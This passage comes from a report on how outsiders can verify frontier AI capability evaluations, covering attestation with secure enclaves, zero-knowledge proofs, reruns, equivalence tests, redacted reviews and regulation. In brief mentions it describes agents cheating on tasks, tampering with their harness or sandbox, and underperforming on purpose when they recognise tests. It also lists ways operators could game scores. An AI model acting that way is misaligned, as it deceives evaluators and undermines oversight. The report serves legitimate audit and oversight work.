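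- *StackWarp* affects protected virtual machines on five generations of AMD processors, according to CISPA, the German research centre where its discoverers work. AMD told SecurityWeek that patches for servers had been available since July 2025, and rated the flaw as low severity.
- Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Whoever has that secret can forge a quote for any firmware version, so checking the version doesn't help. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* responds that firmware has blocked the first stage of the attack since 2021. But Shen and Qin assume an attacker who can put older firmware back, as a machine's operator often can. An auditor would do better to refuse quotes from this generation.

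Side channels, which leak information through things like patterns of memory access, mostly threaten secrecy. They could expose secret tasks or details of a model without making the score wrong. AMD's *TDXRay* discusses a tool that traces memory access patterns in virtual machines protected by Intel TDX, and classifies the techniques as known and out of scope.

Even without forgery, readers have to trust companies whose designs they can't inspect. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to examine. With Intel or AMD chips in someone else's cloud, the cloud company and the chip maker would normally have to collude to deceive a user. With Nitro Enclaves, AWS is both the cloud company and the chip maker. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the same audit on several brands of TEE, so that readers can choose which one to trust.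 This makes the result more credible, but it also puts the secrets at greater risk because breaking any one TEE exposes them.

### Valid quotes for bad runs

A valid attestation quote does not guarantee a correct score, because a faulty grader can also get one. Carefully reviewing the measured code takes a lot of work. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, a cloud system for private AI requests, and examined only selected components in detail.

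An agent could also exploit a bug and take over the harness while it runs. Ordinary attestation would miss this because the registers record software as it loads and stay the same when someone changes a running program in memory, as in Trask and colleagues' example of the administrator who logs in. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its harness or sandbox, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt, but catching such changes requires further measurements during the run. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes one form of such measurement for agents on shared computing clusters, with a system that attests whether an agent's observed actions stayed within limits derived from its authorised job.

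Inputs that arrive after start-up are also missing from the registers unless the measured code hashes them and adds the result to a quote. These inputs include the weights, tasks, settings and any web pages the agent reads. An evaluator could attest the harness and then give it a settings file with a tiny token limit.

The host still decides how much processor time a TEE gets, and designs like PAL*M explicitly exclude denial-of-service attacks from their threat models. A host operator who wants a low score could slow the task machines until agents run out of time, and every quote would remain valid. Limits on tokens or steps are harder to manipulate than limits on time, and the harness can run a short speed test before each task to check for slowing.

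In Trask and colleagues' system, the party that starts the enclave can also switch it off. If that party sees the score first, it can discard unwelcome runs and still have genuine attestation quotes for the run it publishes. Sending the score to the auditor and the host simultaneously prevents this if the harness also logs the start of each run.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and trusted testers

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, runs the model and produces a proof that these weights gave this output for this input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and physical access to the server doesn't make the proof easier to forge.

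Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach, and *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) calls them prohibitive. A slowdown of 1,000 times would turn the 83-minute run into more than 57 days. A developer could instead record every model call and prove only a random sample that the auditor picks afterwards. If a weaker model had produced 10% of the calls, a sample of 29 would include at least one of them with 95% probability. But the proofs would cover only the model's calculations, so the web shop, the command line and the grader would need their own proofs or a TEE.

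The other alternative is for a party everyone trusts to run the test. CAISI and UK AISI have tested systems from OpenAI and Anthropic this way, and according to NIST, both companies made security improvements as a result. Human testers can also investigate a strange transcript or repair a broken task, which a fixed program in a TEE can't.

| Method | Whom a reader has to trust | Extra computing cost | Main gap |
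|---|---|---|---|
| TEE with GPU | Chip makers and whoever can touch the machine | About 1–8% if well configured | Bugs and unmeasured inputs |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof system and its software | Orders of magnitude | Everything outside the model |
| Trusted tester | The tester | None | No independent evidence for outsiders |

For most dangerous capability evaluations, a trusted tester is the practical choice today. A TEE is most useful when the developer won't release the weights and the tester won't reveal the tasks. A government institute could also combine the two by running its secret tasks in a TEE and publishing the attestation quotes.

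### Pilots so far

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried this with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that they ran GPT-2, a small public model standing in for Anthropic's own, on five rows of a public biology dataset, using an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, and all but 71 seconds went on preparing and approving the evaluation. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that this pilot didn't protect any real secrets.

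The second pilot, announced in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), tested a Gemini model from Google DeepMind against confidential prompts. The technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons on topics including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content. Neither AVERI nor the institute could see Google's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

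The enclave was supposed to run only code that both sides had approved. Either side could hide parts of its code, as long as those parts used only approved functions that can't send data out. But Gemini's software depended on too many proprietary functions, and rewriting it was too much work, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google also owned the model under test and operated the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Although the chips came from Intel and Nvidia, the attestation is therefore weak evidence if the developer might be dishonest.

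Both pilots used fixed prompts, with no agent, task machines or egress gateway. Work is under way on some of the missing parts. Irregular and Anthropic have published a white paper on model servers that keep weights inside protected hardware, and NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the developer's and the data owner's assets.

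## Rerunning and judging someone else's evaluation

An auditor who receives the signed 100-task record, with its score of 41, can check it in several ways. The quickest checks take an afternoon and don't involve the model, while the most laborious one amounts to building a second evaluation. It makes sense to start with the quick checks, because they often find the fault and because a rerun is hard to interpret if nobody knows whether the original record is complete.

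### Six checks in order of cost

The auditor verifies the signatures, recomputes the digests and checks that the record is complete. A record that claims 100 attempts should come with 100 transcripts, 100 start entries in the log and a matching number of model calls on the provider's bill. These checks require only the record, the public keys and the logs. They can reveal changed files, unreported runs and a plan written after the result. Most failures are clerical, such as a results file from the wrong day. A missing run is more serious, since the evaluator may have left it out because of its score. Solozobov, citing Nian and colleagues, says logs often lack error paths, retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents. Solozobov's scoring tool can also block records with low scores. Given two versions of an artificial record, it blocked the raw one, which scored 0.542, and passed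 the one with better logging, which scored 0.667.

With the transcripts, the grading code and the correct answers, the auditor can regrade every attempt without running the model. This can catch a grader that rejects correct answers, attempts that a provider's error cut short, and some cheating. For task 37, a short script can check whether the flag appeared in a tool result before the agent submitted it. If it didn't, the agent may have decoded it from another form, remembered it from training or obtained it through a channel that the log doesn't cover, so a person should read that transcript. Regrading can't show whether a transcript is real, though.

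Regrading is also less reliable when a language model does it. Seah and colleagues found that two judge models disagreed with human annotators about 23% and 28% of the time in the part of the international joint exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The models were more lenient than the annotators in most languages. If the humans were right and the two models' errors were independent, the models would disagree with each other on about 38% of runs. An auditor who regrades with a different model should therefore expect many disagreements even if the evaluator was honest, and should have people settle a sample of them.

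**Rebuilding the images** requires the source code, the pinned inputs and the manifest, but still not the model. A mismatch can reveal that someone tampered with the web shop, but it can also come from a timestamp or a bug in the build program, so the auditor should list the differing files before suspecting tampering. A different login page, for example, would need an explanation. While the rebuilt images are running, the auditor can also test every reference solution under the declared network policy.

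**Rerunning a random sample.** The auditor now needs the same model version, settings and harness, and enough tokens for the runs. As with transcripts, the auditor should pick the tasks only after the evaluator has published the record, ideally with a public random number. If 10 of the 100 tasks are broken, a sample of 20 will include at least one of them about 90% of the time. If only 2 are broken, the chance is 36%. The sample is much weaker evidence about the score. If the evaluator and auditor each run the 20 tasks five times, and every attempt has a 50% chance of success, their scores will differ by 14 percentage points or more about one time in twenty by luck alone. The sample is most useful against fraud, because invented transcripts or a much weaker model will often produce a larger gap.

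A full rerun on machines that the evaluator doesn't control can expose a slow processor, an unrecorded memory limit or an operator who interfered. It requires copies of all the images, tasks and graders. With a hosted model, both runs still depend on the developer's servers, so any fault there affects both. A different score doesn't show which site is wrong, but running the saved control model at both sites helps to narrow down the cause.

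**Building an independent version.** The other checks reuse the evaluator's tasks, so they repeat most of the evaluator's mistakes. A second team can start from the harm, the actor who might cause it and the obstacle in the actor's way, then write its own tasks, scaffold and grader. This can expose a clumsy scaffold, an overly strict grader or answers that the model has memorised. The team needs expertise in the field and a version of the model that doesn't refuse the tasks. If the two scores differ, the original may still be right, because the tests may measure different abilities. If both teams find that the model can't do something, their agreement is better evidence than many exact reruns.

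The table matches these checks to the ways a result can go wrong.

| What went wrong | Cheapest check that can reveal it | How the check can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rejects correct answers | Regrading | The auditor reuses the grading code without reading it |
| The developer weakened the scaffold or limits | Reading the settings in the record | The settings look ordinary, and only a better scaffold would show the loss |
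| The evaluator reported the most convenient run | Completeness | The other runs used a different account |
| An operator changed the task files | Rebuilding | The operator changed them after the machine had started |
| An operator slowed the machines | A full rerun elsewhere | The same company runs both sites |
| The agent cheated | Regrading | The transcript doesn't show where the answer came from |
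| The agent underperformed on purpose | An independent version, at best | The agent recognises both tests |

### Deciding that two results agree

Suppose the rerun gives 33 where the evaluator reported 41, with 14 tasks lost and 6 gained. McNemar's test showed earlier that this difference is not statistically significant. That does not show that the two sites agree, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of about 1 point to a fall of about 17. With few runs, an auditor can easily miss a real difference.

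An equivalence test requires evidence of agreement. The parties first fix a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter for the decision. The auditor then tests two hypotheses: that the new site's true score is higher by at least the margin, and that it is lower by at least the margin. If the data reject both at the 5% level, the results are equivalent within that margin. The same test is easy to read off a graph: the 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely within the margin. (It is a 90% interval because each of the two tests allows a 5% error.)

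In the worst case for the 100-task suite, the agent solves every task half the time. Suppose each site runs the suite m times and the margin is 5 points. Both sites use the same tasks, so only the variation between attempts matters:

- One run has a variance of 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25, which is a standard deviation of 5 points.
- The difference between the two sites' averages has a standard error of √(25/m + 25/m) = √(50/m).
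- The 90% interval extends 1.645 × √(50/m) points either side of the observed difference.

| Runs per site | Interval extends either side by | Largest observed difference that passes | Chance of passing if the sites are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6 points | None | 0% |
| 5 | 5.2 points | None | 0% |
| 6 | 4.7 points | 0.25 points | 7% |
| 10 | 3.7 points | 1.3 points | 45% |
| 18 | 2.7 points | 2.3 points | 82% |

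With five runs per site, the test fails even if the two averages match exactly. With six, a pass is barely possible. It takes 18 runs per site to have at least an 80% chance of confirming that two identical sites agree.

For other suites, each site needs about 17.1σ²/δ² runs for 80% power, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the margin, both in points. With a 5-point margin, that means 2 runs for the typical spread on SWE-bench Verified, 3 to 7 for the spreads measured on Cybench, and 21 for the largest spread on Intercode. These figures assume σ is known. If the auditor has to estimate σ from a handful of runs, the test needs more runs.

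The auditor can't make up for an evaluator who ran too little. If the original score of 41 came from a single run, the interval will extend at least 8.2 points either side in this worst case, however often the auditor repeats the suite. Two original runs aren't enough either. With three, the auditor would need at least 28 runs to have any chance of passing. **An evaluator who expects an audit should therefore plan the number of runs with the auditor's margin in mind.**

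That margin should depend on the decision the score will inform. If a score of 60 counts as dangerous and the model scored 41, agreement within 10 points is probably enough, which takes 5 runs per site. If the threshold is 45, the margin can be at most 4 points, which takes 27 runs per site. Often only one direction matters. A regulator worried that a developer has understated a model's ability needs to rule out only a higher score, and with a 5-point margin, 13 runs per site give 80% power to do so. The margin and direction belong in the logged plan, since anyone who picks them after seeing both scores can make almost any two scores count as agreeing.

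Some comparisons will be inconclusive, with the scores neither significantly different nor equivalent, and the auditor should report that. In the Singapore and Korea comparison, for example, five of the six gaps were under 5 points, but with 60 runs on each side the 90% interval could extend up to 15 points either way. With very many runs, two scores can differ significantly and still be equivalent, because the real difference is too small to matter.

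NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the agency's guidance on statistical models for evaluations, warns that common analyses rely on unstated assumptions and confuse different notions of performance. The calculation here, like the drift test, assumes independent runs and applies only to these 100 tasks. Equivalent averages can also hide changes in individual tasks.

### Secrets and outside checks

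All these checks are easier if everything is public, but published tasks end up in training data, cyber tasks and their transcripts may reveal working exploits, and developers treat their model weights as secret. If everything is private, however, readers have to accept the evaluator's judgement.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible, because outsiders can't tell a careful evaluator from an overly friendly one if both publish only a verdict. Publishing would also let companies learn from one another's methods, which is hard to arrange in private. Cotra accepts some limits. The evaluation group METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, to which Cotra contributed, described METR's methods but didn't include its prompts or code. Readers also still have to trust that the evaluator isn't lying, and signed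 records and hardware are meant to reduce that need for trust.

Cotra also thinks it is too early to focus on verification, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify. That is a good objection to auditing a claim like "the risk is low". It applies much less to a claim that a named model solved 41 of 100 fixed tasks, although a company may use that number to support the vaguer claim.

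An evaluator can publish part of a suite and keep the rest private. If the tasks were divided at random, a model that does much better on the public part has probably seen it in training. But with 50 tasks in each part and one run, a gap of less than about 20 percentage points could be due to chance. One part may also be harder than the other. Comparing the gap with the gap for an older model, trained before the tasks were published, helps correct for this.

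For the private part, there are several ways to let someone check the work.

In **escrow**, the evaluator deposits the tasks, images, answers and transcripts with a third party, which opens them on an agreed date or if there is a dispute. The signed record should include the package's digest. Readers have to trust that the third party will keep the material safe and open it when the conditions are met, and that the package works. An independent engineer should rebuild and run the suite from the package when it is deposited. Otherwise, a missing file may be discovered only during a dispute.

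**On-site access** lets the auditor examine the material at the company. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has started giving METR staff employee-like access and is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. An on-site auditor can follow up on a strange log entry immediately, but works on the company's machines and sees what its systems show. Readers also have to trust that the auditor is independent.

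Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has authority only as long as Anthropic allows it, and is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. More access won't answer these objections, because they are about who does the checking. A signed record that a second auditor can check would help with some of them.

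**Redacted transcripts** let a wider audience see most of the evidence. Even with a Merkle tree over the messages, readers have to trust the stated reason for each removal, and they can't tell whether the missing messages would have changed their view.

In a **private rerun**, someone who holds the secret tasks runs them and publishes the score. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle images and text. Readers have to trust the tester's tasks and grader. If the tester uses the developer's hosted interface, every prompt also passes through the developer's servers, so the developer could save the tasks and they would no longer be secret at the next test. Running the test in an enclave that protects both sides' secrets avoids this, if the enclave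 covers the model server too.

### What reviewers saw and readers didn't

METR's work with Anthropic shows that withheld evidence can affect a reviewer's judgment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards. But examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

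The reviewers used only the internal report, so they didn't regrade or rerun anything. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and its feedback didn't change any conclusions. Still, if a company can block a critical review without anyone knowing, the published ones may be more favourable than average.

Later terms dealt with part of this problem by letting METR disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR used that right in its study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR published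 a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

The redactions concerned a number close to a threshold. Anthropic's public report said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true value above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private report and other internal data, agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the July models had already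 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A similar disclosure would suit capability evaluations. It would state who could redact or veto, whether they did, and whether any conclusion depended on the missing material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already included a shorter form. It stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

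Many outside evaluations involve much less access. METR (2026) based its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It also ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access to the model and its reasoning. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit. The summary doesn't describe a rerun of the 212 benchmarks, so readers still have to trust Anthropic for those scores.

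### What the rules ask for

The EU's Code of Practice has the most detailed requirements. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. These companies must have independent external evaluators assess their models, unless a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the access evaluators should get, including access to the model's internal activations, its reasoning and the versions with the fewest safety measures.

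The *Code of Practice for GPAI* requires an independent evaluator to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and to reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. It is debatable whether a developer's right to veto publication counts as such control, since the evaluator can still reach any conclusion but may be unable to publish it.

The code also requires developers to keep a detailed description of their evaluations, with the results, for at least 10 years after a model goes on the market, and to give it to the regulator on request. It suggests showing that a result is sound by disclosing the environment's parameters, inspecting transcripts and rerunning tests in different environments. Published summaries may omit sensitive commercial information. None of these provisions requires an environment that outsiders can rebuild, or an attestation of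 what ran. The test may therefore become impossible to run while its description is still on file. More than half of the container images from 2023 that Malka and colleagues looked for had disappeared within three years.

US guidance is voluntary. In comments on the draft NIST AI 800-2, Princeton researchers describe its three stages as choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. They consider this structure sound but point to their own research on agent reliability as relevant. The international network's guidance, NAAIMES (2026), excludes agents from its scope but notes that many of its practices apply to them. It doesn't cover how to interpret results.

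ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes disclosure principles for developers, governments and independent testers, so that readers can compare their results. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such pledges help auditors get access, but they don't ensure that there will be a record worth checking. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, made a similar point about METR's new access at Anthropic, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

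### Who can afford this

A small evaluator may reasonably object that these demands would leave the field to large companies and governments. METR's study of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. A university group that finds a worrying ability in a new model can't spend half a year documenting it, and by then the finding may be out of date.

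Requirements like these can also reward good paperwork over good testing. In Solozobov's comparison of four records, an artificial log made to illustrate good documentation scored highest. A poor test can have perfect digests, signatures and timestamps, and a hurried official may prefer it to an excellent test with an untidy record. An evaluator with a fixed budget might then spend money on signing that would have been better spent on improving the scaffold or repairing a few tasks.

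However, the effort can vary with the decision that depends on the result. For an exploratory finding, it is enough to archive the images, keep the transcripts and write a manifest, and a harness can do most of that automatically. If a company cites the score when releasing a model, an outsider should also check the record and regrade the transcripts. A rebuild and a full rerun make sense when a score is close to a danger threshold, and an independent version of the evaluation makes sense when a mistake could lead to severe harm.

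Computing often costs less than the skilled people an audit needs. Running the 100-task suite 18 times takes 1,800 attempts. At a million tokens each, they would cost about $2,200 at the GPU price Schnabl and colleagues measured for a small open model. A frontier model would cost far more, but the developer can supply the tokens, as Anthropic did for METR. People who can tell a broken task from a weak model are harder to supply, and they would be less independent if the developer paid them.

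Results that someone benefits from also need closer checking. Developers have reason to want low scores, so a regulator that can afford only one full rerun should choose an evaluation that scored just below the threshold.
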